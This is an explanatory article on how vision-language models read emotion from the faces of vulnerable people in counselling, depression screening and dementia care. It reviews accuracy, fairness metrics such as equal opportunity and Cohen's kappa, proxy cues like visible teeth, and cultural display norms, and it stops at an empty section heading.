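# Bias and Privacy When Vision-Language Models Read Emotion from the Faces of Vulnerable People

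## Emotion recognition from faces and the people it is used on

Facial emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label or score to a person's face. For most of the field's history, this software was a classifier that did nothing else. Developers now also use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, so one model can both label a face and hold a conversation. Finished or experimental versions of emotion recognition and closely related software appear in counselling chatbots, video therapy, depression screening and dementia care. These uses raise concerns about bias, because the labels may be wrong more often for some groups of people than for others, and about privacy, because a camera that captures an expression also captures an identifiable face.

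### From a feeling to a reply

A client is a person who receives counselling or emotional support from a human or from software. Suppose a client opens a support chatbot with her phone's camera on. She has barely slept for a week and feels hopeless, but she types "I'm fine" and holds a small smile. The software labels her face "happy", and the chatbot cheerfully asks about her plans for the weekend.

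This exchange contains a feeling (hopelessness), an expression (the smile), a label ("happy") and a reply, and an error can enter at each step. The client's face may not show what she feels, either because she is hiding it or because faces reveal feelings less reliably than the software requires. Psychologists dispute how reliable faces are. The software may also mislabel the expression, for instance in poor light. Even a correct label can lead to a bad reply if the chatbot gives the words "I'm fine" more weight than a face labeled "sad". Here the software arguably described the expression correctly, since the client did smile, but the chatbot then mistook the expression for her emotion.

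The example is close to a real design. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that detects emotions from the user's face in real time and combines them with the typed text.

An emotion label can be a category or a pair of scores. A category is a word from a fixed list, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, plus neutral. The scores measure valence, which is how pleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated it is. Panic would score low on valence and high on arousal, while hopeless exhaustion would score low on both. Scores can show a gradual decline that leaves the category unchanged, but they can be nearly identical for fear and anger, which call for different replies. Some datasets and models supply both kinds of label. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) notes that AffectNet, a collection of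 nearly a million face photographs, has eight categories as well as valence and arousal labels. In the experiments of *Reading Smiles* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o returned an emotion and both scores for each face.

Whichever kind a test uses, the "correct" label usually comes from onlookers. In *Affective computing has changed*, Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) say researchers turned to perceived emotion because self-reports of inner emotion are subjective. But onlookers disagree. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a video clip that six annotators label neutral and four label sad. The benchmark counts "sad" as an error, though nobody knows what the person felt. They ran a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 11,697 clips. Where annotators had disagreed, 62% of the model's wrong answers matched a label that at least one of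 the ten annotators had chosen, compared with 43% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among similar clips. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement among people, and even a perfect score would show only that the model's labels match what most onlookers thought.

Older classifiers were trained only on labelled faces. A developer collected thousands of photographs, had people label each one, and trained a network to reproduce the labels. The resulting classifier returns a word from a fixed list or a pair of scores, and does not use anything the client types. A VLM is trained on a wide range of images and text. The developer asks it in words which emotion a face shows, and can change the list of emotions by changing the question. The developer can also include the conversation in the request, so that the model processes it together with the picture. Language can in this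 way replace or reduce the need for expression labels, according to the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026).

This flexibility has come with somewhat lower accuracy. Schuller and colleagues tested models on 3,500 AffectNet photographs in seven equal categories. LLaVA-1.5, a small VLM from 2023, labelled 39.3% correctly, compared with 43.9% for a classifier trained on a different set of labelled faces. Random guessing would get 14.3%. Newer models do better, but training on labelled faces still helps them. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, Qwen3-VL labelled 58% of clips correctly with no training on that dataset and 75% after training on part of it. Because the first study used photographs and the second used short videos, the difference between 39% and 58% cannot be attributed to better models alone.

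### The people and the products

A vulnerable user is someone whom an error or a loss of privacy could harm more than it would harm most people, such as a child, a person in mental distress or a person with dementia. Vulnerability depends as much on circumstances as on diagnosis. A nursing-home resident who cannot speak has no way to correct the software, and a client in crisis at night may have nobody else to turn to.

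The documented chatbots that analyse a client's face are research prototypes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to act as a therapist who receives the client's photograph along with the dialogue. The clients were synthetic, with lines written by GPT-4 and faces taken from AffectNet. In making the 429 dialogues, the researchers left out happy faces, because this kind of therapy deals with negative emotions, and deleted dialogues in which raters found the face and the words inconsistent. The remaining dialogues therefore give a model little training on clients who smile and type "I'm fine".

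*DELTA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps further. One component answers questions about what the video and audio contain, another turns the answers into a structured summary of the client's mental state, and a third writes the reply from that summary. With GPT-5.2 writing the replies, the system raised the quality score, as judged by another AI model, from 80.1 to 83.4 out of 100. The test scenes came from the television drama *In Treatment*, so the faces belonged to actors.

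Some commercial chatbots show users video but may not receive video from them. Vitally Therapy AI's wellness app shows users a talking avatar, and the launch report, Speech Technology's *Vitally Therapy AI Launches AI Wellness App Featuring Live Avatar Video Conversations*, does not mention analyzing users' faces. Stanford Medicine's *Going beyond ‘How often do you feel blue?’* describes reading facial expressions as something AI therapists could add later, after starting with text.

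Emotion-recognition tools for human therapists are already on the market. MorphCast's *Emotion AI Video Conference for Telehealth* shows therapists a patient's emotional shifts on a live dashboard during a video session and produces a report they can export afterwards. The user can switch the analysis off. The product description includes no accuracy figures and does not identify the type of model. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Contextual Analysis in Therapy Sessions*, Jafri, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe a VLM-based tool for the same purpose that is still a prototype. It cuts session recordings into clips of the patient, gives each clip to a video model with the transcript and some preliminary labels, and assembles the answers into a timeline with an explanation for each label. They call their results preliminary.

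In wellbeing screening, it is harder to tell products from experiments and to tell what part the face plays. The American company Videra Health (2025) launched Check on Mom, a free video screener for postpartum depression that analyses spoken words and non-verbal cues. *Exploring the Science Behind AI Mental Health Assessments* (Talbot, 2025) lists facial movements and gaze among the signals in such assessments and reports that behavioural health organisations have deployed Videra's technology. But the article's validation figures are for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement. The depression, anxiety and trauma model in Videra Health's *npj Digital Medicine Publishes Videra Research on Single-Question Video Mental Health Assessment* uses words and voice, so neither result supports a claim about emotion in the face.

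The French app Emobot takes occasional snapshots through the phone's front camera. NDTV's *Your Phone's Selfie Camera Can Now Detect Depression. Here's How* (2025) reported that it is a medical device in France, that psychiatrists prescribe it and that hundreds of patients use it. NRx Pharmaceuticals' conference poster *The Depression Thermometer* (2026) described Emobot's EMOCARE system as investigational, though the two sources may refer to different countries or versions. The poster reports close agreement with clinicians' depression ratings in 45 adults, but the score combines facial data with voice, movement and phone use, and Emobot paid for the studies. MoodCapture, a similar app from Dartmouth College, is a research prototype. Dartmouth's *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024) reported that it identified early symptoms of depression with 75% accuracy in a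 study of 177 people diagnosed with major depression.

The most widespread product estimates pain, a task related to emotion recognition but distinct from it. PainChek combines facial analysis with a checklist that a carer fills in, and is meant for people who cannot say where or how much it hurts. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), allowed its sale for non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, as an aid to trained staff and not as a standalone diagnostic tool. PainChek's *20 million pain assessments. a voice for every person* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 organisations use it. The 20 million include assessments in which the person simply gives a number for the pain, which are now nearly as numerous as those with facial analysis. LaingBuisson News' *Cinnamon Care Collection to roll out AI-powered pain technology* reports that one operator in Britain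 plans to introduce PainChek in all 23 of its care homes.

### Counting errors, and counting them by group

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so a figure like MoodCapture's 75% doesn't show what kinds of mistakes make up the other 25%. The software can miss distress by labeling a distressed person fine (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by labeling a person who is fine distressed (a false positive). These mistakes cause different harms. In its order on PainChek, the FDA says that a falsely low pain score can leave pain untreated and a falsely high one can lead to inappropriate treatment.

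Accuracy combines these errors, which can hide a difference between groups. In the invented counts below, 20 of 100 clients in each group are in distress.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, label "distressed" | 18 | 10 |
| Distressed, label "fine" (missed distress) | 2 | 10 |
| Fine, label "fine" | 68 | 76 |
| Fine, label "distressed" (false alarm) | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
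| Share of distressed clients missed | 10% | 50% |
| Share of fine clients with a false alarm | 15% | 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The accuracy gap, the difference between the groups in the share of correct answers, is zero. Yet the software misses 10% of distressed clients in group A and 50% in group B. The equal opportunity gap measures this disparity as the difference between the groups in the share of true cases that the system detects, which here is 90% minus 50%, or 40 percentage points. Some studies, such as *FairSSL* (2025), report the ratio of the two shares instead. For these counts it would be 0.56, where 1 means equality.

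The idea comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had decisions such as loans in mind and required that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a true case, Ŷ = 1 for a positive answer from the software and A for the group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

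For a client in distress, the equivalent of getting the loan is having somebody notice the distress. The criterion ignores false alarms, which are three times as common for group A in the table. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal false alarm rates as well.

Hosseini and colleagues applied these measures to faces. They treated each expression as the positive case and checked, for instance, whether a model detected "sad" less often in Black people than in White people. They scored each model by the expression on which it was most biased, since an average could hide a severe failure. Of the seven models they compared, two of the more modern designs (ViT and CLIP) had the highest overall bias, though they often matched or beat the others on accuracy.

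Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Software that labelled every client in the table "fine" would have an accuracy of 80% but a kappa of 0, so kappa is useful when distress is rare. Because kappa treats the software as another rater, it can also be used to compare the software's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

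Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, using 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was only 0.20 across all 40 emotions, and 0.47 on the five they agreed on most. On those five, eleven VLMs averaged 0.43 agreement with a single expert when the researchers scored the models' written answers, which is below the agreement between two experts. The average rose to 0.55, above the agreement between two experts, when the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability the model gave to "yes".

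## How a vision-language model turns a client's face into a reply

Each time a client sends a message, the chatbot's software picks frames from the video of the client's face. A VLM converts the frames into numbers and then into a label or description, which shapes the reply. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2025) built such a chatbot. Their paper, *Using Nonverbal Cues in Empathic Multi-Modal LLM-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, includes its prompts, error counts and a trial with 200 people.

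### From video frames to a reply

The chatbot runs in a web browser. It takes five frames a second from the webcam and crops each one to the face plus a small margin. It then arranges the frames from the last four seconds, up to 20, in a grid so that a model built for still images can process the sequence. When the client sends a message, the grid goes with it. If a client winces at the chatbot's last reply and then types for half a minute, the grid no longer includes the wince, so the chatbot can't respond to it. Other systems sample differently. In *Chehre*, for example, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) gave most of the models they tested 32 evenly spaced frames per video, whatever its length.

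The VLM's image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, for example, resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, which gives 576 vectors. The model maps these vectors into the same space as its word vectors, a design that *Reading Smiles* describes as standard. The language model then processes the picture, the instructions and the conversation together. Besides the client's expression, the vectors carry signs of the client's age, skin colour and glasses, and of the lighting, and any of these can affect the emotion label.

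The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The written label therefore hides how close the alternatives were. Hallmen and colleagues recovered some of this information with their yes-or-no questions, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

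P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Three of the four experts saw elation in one portrait, but Gemma-4-12B left it out of its written list of emotions. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, yet this was higher than for 84% of the portraits, so the probability contained a weak but correct signal that was missing from the written answer. On 2,052 real photographs of posed expressions, however, using probabilities raised average accuracy by only three percentage points.

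The wording of the prompt can also change which emotions the model reports. Hallmen and colleagues rescored published answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the five emotions that experts agreed on most. When the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions per face, the model agreed with the experts no better than chance (a weighted kappa of −0.001). When the prompt gave worked examples and set no number, kappa was 0.43. Assigning the model a personality can change its labels too. When Azari and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni to answer as an unfriendly and dominant person, it dropped "amazed" and "excited" from its labels for one video and kept only "surprised". A chatbot that asks one model both to play a therapist and to label the face may therefore get different labels than it would from a plain request.

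Schmidmaier and colleagues gave these jobs to separate models. GPT-4o mini receives only the grid and returns a short description, with a score from 0 to 1 for each of nine states, including sadness, agreement and contemplation. The software attaches this text to the client's message, and GPT-4o writes the reply from both. This keeps the pictures separate from the conversation, but GPT-4o can't check the labels against the pictures.

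### How often the labels were right

Before the trial, Schmidmaier and colleagues tested 2024 versions of both models on three kinds of input. The photographs were small, black and white, and evenly divided among seven labels.

| Input | Test material | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 1,400 photographs | 86–87% | 84% |
| Blendshapes | The same 1,400 photographs | 35–36% | 30% |
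| Grid of video frames | 54 short videos | 53–58% | 36–44% |

Blendshapes are numerical scores for facial movements, such as how far the left eyebrow is lowered. A system can send them in place of the picture to protect privacy, but in this test GPT-4o was much less accurate with them. Given 52 scores per face, it labelled 304 faces happy when only 200 were. Of the 200 sad faces, it labelled only 21 sad and 41 happy. The researchers suspect that the scores describe some parts of the face in too little detail.

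The 86–87% accuracy on photographs is well above the 49% and 56% that earlier studies reported for GPT-4 models. Schmidmaier and colleagues attribute the difference to balanced data and better labels. But they also chose the photographs on which human raters agreed most for each label. Those are easier to classify, so the figure probably overstates accuracy on everyday faces.

It also overstates the accuracy of the finished chatbot, which uses GPT-4o mini and a grid of frames. In the test closest to that set-up, accuracy was 36–44%, though 54 videos are too few for a precise estimate. On photographs, GPT-4o mini labelled 193 of 200 sad faces sad, but it also labelled 74 of 200 neutral faces sad. GPT-4o labelled 29 of the neutral faces sad.

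### What the face changed for 200 users

Schmidmaier and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, from 21 countries, and randomly split them into four groups of 50. Each person had two conversations of five to ten minutes with the chatbot, one about a difficult situation at work or university and one about a difficult encounter with a stranger. They rated the chatbot afterwards on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the median ratings for each group.

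| Group | Face used in replies | Perceived empathy | "Recognized my facial expressions" | Emotional language in replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No camera | 79.2 | 5.5 | 8.5% of words |
| Placebo | No, but camera on | 78.6 | 53.8 | 8.4% |
| Face | With each message | 82.5 | 61.0 | 7.8% |
| Face and unprompted replies | With each message and during long silences | 82.2 | 69.2 | 7.4% |

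The study included a placebo group because a camera can change how people behave and what they believe about a chatbot, even if the chatbot does not use the pictures. People in this group switched on their cameras and were told that the chatbot could respond to their expressions, but it replied only to their text. Schmidmaier and colleagues describe these faces as captured but not processed. But their results include emotion labels for the group, so software apparently analysed the pictures at some point without passing the labels to the chatbot.

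The differences in perceived empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.63). People in the placebo group credited the chatbot with recognising their expressions almost as much as people in the "face" group, whose faces it really used, and the difference was not significant. A client may therefore not be able to tell from the conversation whether the camera matters.

With face input, the replies contained more words about seeing, fewer words expressing certainty and less emotional language. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that the replies were more restrained because GPT-4o mini detected at least some "neutral" expression in nearly every grid. If so, a client who describes something painful with a neutral expression could get a less emotional reply with the camera on than with it off.

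GPT-4o mini also gave sadness a score of at least 0.01 in more than half of a typical user's messages. The topics may have upset participants, but the model's tendency to label neutral faces sad could produce the same result. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody checked the labels against what participants felt. Participants reported only moderate emotion, so the results provide little evidence about clients in acute distress.

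### One photograph or several signals

Kim and colleagues' system gives the client's photograph directly to the model that writes the reply. Their dataset, M2CoSC, pairs one photograph with a whole therapy dialogue, so the client's face stays the same from the introduction to the closing suggestion. GPT-4 Vision received the photograph and wrote the therapist's lines. One version of the trained LLaVA-1.5 also had to identify the facial expression, the client's negative thought and the reasoning error behind it, and use them in its later replies.

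Two psychotherapists compared this version's replies with those of a model that had the same training but did not use the extra steps. They preferred this version in 71% of comparisons in the introduction, where the therapist mainly expresses empathy, but in only 46% in the next stage, which explores the client's thoughts. Naming the expression may help most at the start, although the clients were invented.

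It is less clear how much the photograph helped. LLaMA2, a text-only model, hardly improved after training on the same dialogues, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the photographs help. But LLaMA2 and LLaVA are different models, so training LLaVA with and without the photographs would have been a cleaner test. The researchers also report a dangerous failure in which the trained model did not suggest professional help when a client expressed suicidal thoughts. They attribute this to the fixed stages of the dialogue.

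In DELTA, a system by Yang and colleagues, two language models, called agents, send questions to the model that receives the recording. One agent's questions cover the client's appearance in the video and the other's cover the voice, over two rounds. Unlike M2CoSC, DELTA uses moving faces and sound, and it leaves a written record of the evidence behind each reply.

To test whether a reply suits the client's emotional state, Yang and colleagues use classifiers that estimate the client's emotions from the face, the voice and the words. Each estimate is a distribution, such as 70% sad, 20% neutral and 10% angry. Another estimate gives the emotions in the reply. For a reply distribution p and a client distribution q, the distance d between them is:

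d(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where m = ½(p + q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the distributions are identical, d is 0. The final score gives the three signals equal weight:

score = ⅓ [(1 − d_face) + (1 − d_voice) + (1 − d_words)]

The researchers multiply this score by 100. With GPT-5.2 writing the replies, DELTA raised the match with the client's words from 51.7 to 60.1, but the match with the face only from 29.4 to 30.6. With GPT-4o, DELTA lowered the match with the face from 31.9 to 29.8. DELTA's benefit therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from closer attention to the face. The face classifier's mistakes also affect the score. If the classifier labels a forced smile happy, a cheerful reply scores higher.

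### Visible teeth as a shortcut

A model can also reach the right label by relying on a proxy cue, a visible feature that it uses as a shortcut to an emotion label. *Reading Smiles* tested ten VLMs for one such cue, visible teeth, on the same 3,500 AffectNet photographs that Schuller and colleagues had used, with 500 for each label. Teeth were visible in 378 of the happy faces but only 146 of the sad and 112 of the neutral faces, so a model that treated teeth as a sign of happiness would often be right.

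Nearly all the models did worse on faces without visible teeth. The best model's average recall (the share of faces with each emotion that it labeled correctly, averaged over the seven labels) fell from 0.56 to 0.45. The study calls this model GPT-4o, but its full results list GPT-4o-mini. A classifier trained only on facial expressions also fell, from 0.46 to 0.39, so the weakness is not unique to VLMs.

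This drop could mean that the models rely on teeth, or that the photographs without teeth show fainter expressions, since people often show their teeth when an expression is strong. Comparing each photograph with a copy that has the teeth edited out would separate the two explanations, but the study compared different photographs.

The prompt also asked GPT-4o whether teeth were visible, and it sometimes reported teeth that were not there. On those photographs, its average recall was only 0.33, most of its answers were "happiness", and it labelled every surprised face happy. *Reading Smiles* interprets this as the model inferring a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile. But the prompt's answer format put the emotion before the teeth, so the model may instead have reported teeth to fit a label it had already written.

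In GPT-4o's own descriptions, raised eyebrows were a stronger cue than visible teeth. With the other reported features held constant, raised eyebrows were associated with a valence score 0.64 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.08 higher for visible teeth. But if a model does treat teeth as a sign of happiness, it would miss a distressed client who gives a broad, polite smile.

### How well models did in 2026 tests

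Results from 2026 range from poor to better than a single expert, depending on the faces and the scoring. Hallmen and colleagues found models that beat a single expert for five emotions in computer-generated portraits, but only one of their eleven models was significantly better than the average of three experts.

Moving faces and a wider range of expressions are harder for models to label. Azari and colleagues filmed 203 students acting out emojis and transferred their movements to computer-generated faces. About 30 other students then rated each of the 2,111 videos against a list of up to six labels. In July and August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the highest-rated label for 43.5% of the videos and GPT-5.6-Terra for 42.7%. Four open models did so for between 21% and 33%.

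These figures do not mean that models have become worse since GPT-4o scored 87%, because many of the emoji expressions have no standard label and the students often disagreed about them. On the 300 videos with the least disagreement, Gemini and GPT-5.6-Terra both reached about 60%. But for 18% of the videos, GPT-5.6-Terra gave "None" as one of its two answers even though the raters had clearly seen an expression, an error that would matter in counselling. Gemini made this error for 3%.

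Poor recordings lower accuracy too. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on emotion recognition with degraded or missing signals. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, scored 46.6 out of 100, and the small GPT-5.4-nano scored 26.2. Neither this test nor the emoji test included the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so the best current systems may do better.

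Audio made up for part of the loss. When the researchers degraded facial detail, Gemini 3.1 Flash's F1 score, weighted by how common each emotion is, was 49.8 with audio and 37.3 without it. A chatbot that combines a camera with typed messages, like the one by Schmidmaier and colleagues, has no audio to compensate for a poor picture.

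## How culture and self-control change what a distressed face shows

A correct label for an expression helps a counselling chatbot only if expressions match feelings closely enough. Psychologists have disagreed about how closely the two match since Charles Darwin wrote *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872). Part of the disagreement concerns culture, because people learn when to show or hide distress.

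### The dispute over universal expressions

Basic emotion theory, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a handful of emotions have their own facial expressions, which people everywhere make and recognise. Most emotion recognition software offers the usual six as labels. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's most famous evidence, a study in which Ekman and Wallace Friesen asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised American ones. But the expressions were posed, so they show that the two groups share an idea of what grief looks like, not that grieving people look that way.

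Ekman and Friesen later developed a coding system that numbers facial muscle movements, called action units. Anger, for instance, should combine a lowered brow (unit 4) with tightened eyelids (unit 7). Researchers can use the system to check how often the predicted movements appear when people are angry.

Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, think the movements appear too rarely for the theory to hold. In their view, the brain constructs an emotion and its expression in the moment from context and past experience, so anger has no single expression. Barrett writes in Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* that people in urban cultures scowl, fully or partly, only about 35% of the time when angry. They also scowl when concentrating. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites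 a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 76 studies, covering all six emotions and 4,487 people. The predicted expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, and its correlation with the emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Suppose a client is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and, in line with the 35% figure, scowls in 35 of those 100. Suppose she also scowls in 45 (5%) of the other 900. Software that detected every scowl and labelled it "angry" would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments, and 45 of its 80 "angry" labels would be wrong.

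Basic emotion theorists accept that people's faces can show the same emotion differently. They attribute this to influences that change the expression but not the emotion, such as social rules, deliberate self-control and differences in facial muscles. A client who hides her anger and a client who never scowls when angry look much the same to a chatbot.

Much larger datasets seem to favour the universal view. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a study of six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled 16 kinds of facial expression, such as those people associate with amusement or awe, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or fireworks. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context in each of 12 world regions, then compared the regions. The regions had about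 70% of these associations in common, and neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

That study compared expressions with situations, not feelings, so the result would look the same if people everywhere smiled at weddings because guests are supposed to smile. Barrett also objects that the raters who labelled the training videos could choose only emotion words, such as "angry", not physical descriptions, such as "scowling". The raters were English speakers in India, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, and they rated 186,744 clips of one to three seconds each. Cowen and Prasad report that the network did equally well across demographic groups, but the images in that check had similar labels, so it doesn't answer Barrett's objection.

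*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring feelings because its researchers asked people what they had felt. They collected 45,231 facial reactions to emotional videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings, so faces carry some information about emotion. Many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions even though they accompanied similar feelings. Software that uses the same threshold for frown intensity everywhere could therefore miss more distress in one culture than in another. People also have less reason to hide their feelings when watching a video than when telling a stranger about a loss.

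Rachael Jack and colleagues (2012) studied what people expect emotions to look like. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* explains that the researchers showed participants 1.25-second animations of faces with random combinations of action units and asked which emotion each face expressed. They used the answers to work out which movements led people to each label. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that the 15 European participants associated each of the six emotions with its own set of movements. For the 15 Chinese participants, the sets overlapped, and the eyes carried more of the information than the mouth. The experiment measured only these 30 people's expectations, not how their own faces move, but such expectations shape the onlookers' labels that most tests use to score software.

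In 2026, Barrett and colleagues published an analysis of machine-learning studies from both camps in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They concluded that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had built into them, and so could not settle the dispute, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). The video study illustrates the problem, since a network that learns only emotion words will output emotion words whether or not the person felt anything. A VLM that must pick one of seven emotions for a face has the same limitation.

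The report gives the same 35% figure for scowling in anger and says that it comes from Western studies, so it may not hold elsewhere. It also says that Barrett and colleagues expect AI to become more reliable if researchers test the same varied data under rival theories and include voice, words and context. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes how a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors in 2020 to open when someone smiled, which gave employees a reason to smile whatever they felt.

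### Display norms

Display norms are a culture's or group's unwritten rules about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly. A person can follow them in four ways, and each has a different effect on software:

| What the person does | Example | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies the expression | Cries harder at a funeral than she would alone | Distress, perhaps exaggerated |
| Damps it | Lets only a slight frown show | Mild sadness or neutral |
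| Neutralises it | Keeps a blank face | Neutral |
| Masks it | Smiles over grief | Happy |

Damping, neutralising and masking can all cause the software to miss distress. Masking is the hardest to detect because the face clearly shows a different emotion, which the software may label with high confidence.

The psychologist David Matsumoto and colleagues studied these norms outside the laboratory, in athletes who had just won or lost a match at the 2004 Olympics. Gallant and colleagues include this work in their review of 21 studies of how people from different cultures produce expressions. Many of the studies contrast individualistic cultures, which value self-expression, with collectivist ones, which put more weight on group harmony. These five bear most directly on hidden distress:

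| People | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Japanese and American students | Watched stressful videos | With a high-status experimenter in the room, Japanese students smiled over negative feelings, while Americans kept the same expressions |
| 84 Olympic athletes | Had just won or lost | First expressions were alike, but within seconds athletes from collectivist cultures masked their emotions more |
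| 140 athletes, some of them blind | Had just won or lost | Pride looked similar everywhere, but athletes from individualistic countries showed less shame |
| 98 Hmong American and European American students | Recalled and described strong emotions | The groups differed only in how many smiled without raising their cheeks when recalling happiness |
| 149 children under four | Played matching games | Japanese children showed less shame, pride and sadness than American children |

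The Olympic results suggest that the same face can show a universal reaction first and then an expression shaped by a learned norm. A chatbot that uses only the last few seconds of video, like Schmidmaier and colleagues', may therefore miss the first reaction and receive only the composed face.

The evidence does not support a simple rule that people from collectivist cultures hide their feelings and people from individualistic ones show them. Shame showed the opposite pattern, and students who described their own memories hardly differed between cultures. Gallant and colleagues also warn that researchers often use nationality as a stand-in for culture and so overlook variation within a country. In another study they reviewed, three-year-old Chinese girls adopted by American families made more disgusted expressions than Chinese girls in China, which suggests that the difference comes from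 upbringing rather than ancestry. A chatbot could therefore easily misjudge a client's display norms if it inferred them from her appearance.

The review concludes that spontaneous expressions are largely universal and that posed ones vary more. But of the 14 studies of spontaneous expressions in its summary of results, eight found some cultural difference, mostly in how often or how strongly people showed an expression. All four studies of posed expressions found differences. Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019), in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, had 65 people imitate standard photographs and act out their own reactions to set scenarios. Participants produced clearer expressions when they imitated the photographs, and their disgust did not match the standard expression. High accuracy on standard photographs may therefore be a poor predictor of how well software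 would read the same people's own expressions.

### Recognising one's own group

People recognise emotions more accurately on faces from their own cultural group, an effect known as the in-group advantage. The psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found support for it in a meta-analysis, although people also recognised many expressions on faces from other cultures.

One explanation is that expressions have something like regional accents. In a study that Gallant and colleagues summarise, 108 students from China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed 22 emotions. The core movements were similar, but the researchers identified 104 accents, such as Chinese students lowering their heads more often for negative emotions. Another study compared posed expressions from Quebec and Gabon and found larger differences for emotions that arise mainly between people, such as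 shame, anger and sadness, than for fear and disgust.

People in some cultures also smile with their mouths closed more often than people in others. *Reading Smiles* suggests that several VLMs may treat visible teeth as a sign of happiness, which could lead them to rate equally happy people differently. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* notes that people in Western societies commonly associate a broad smile with competence, while people in Eastern cultures may associate it with naivety or incompetence.

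The in-group advantage affects software through its labels. If people from one culture label faces from many others, their mistakes become part of the "correct" answers, and a model can score well by repeating them. This can also distort comparisons of accuracy by ethnic appearance, because a lower score for one group may reflect worse labels as well as worse performance by the model on that group.

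Some studies avoid part of this problem by asking people in their own language what expressions mean. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues asked 5,833 people in six countries to copy expressions from photographs and rate what each one conveyed. Because many different people copied each expression, the researchers could train a network to predict the expression's meaning in each culture while ignoring the person's appearance. The meanings still came from deliberate imitations rather than from what the participants felt.

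### A client who smiles while describing a loss

A client might smile as she tells a counsellor that her brother has died. She may be masking her grief, being polite, or remembering something funny that he did. The smile looks much the same in each case, and her words alone may not be enough to tell which it is. If a client holds back tears in front of a stranger, the software may classify her face as neutral and miss the effort. Illness and medication can also leave a face blank.

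When a client smiles while talking about grief, a human counsellor can ask about the mismatch or wait to see whether the smile lasts. A chatbot could do the same if it assessed the words and the expression separately and treated a conflict between them as a reason to ask. If it instead combines them into one emotion score, the smile may offset some of the grief expressed in the words. Developers also need examples of clients who smile in this way, but Kim and colleagues' therapy dataset has few.

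None of the 21 studies in the review took place in counselling. The experiment with the Japanese and American students is relevant because a client may also see a counsellor as a person of high status. Describing emotional memories, as students did in the other experiment, is closer to what clients do, and culture made little difference there. Neither experiment used software as the audience. A client might hide less from a chatbot because nobody is watching, or more because she thinks somebody will see the recording.

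### Whether models know the norms

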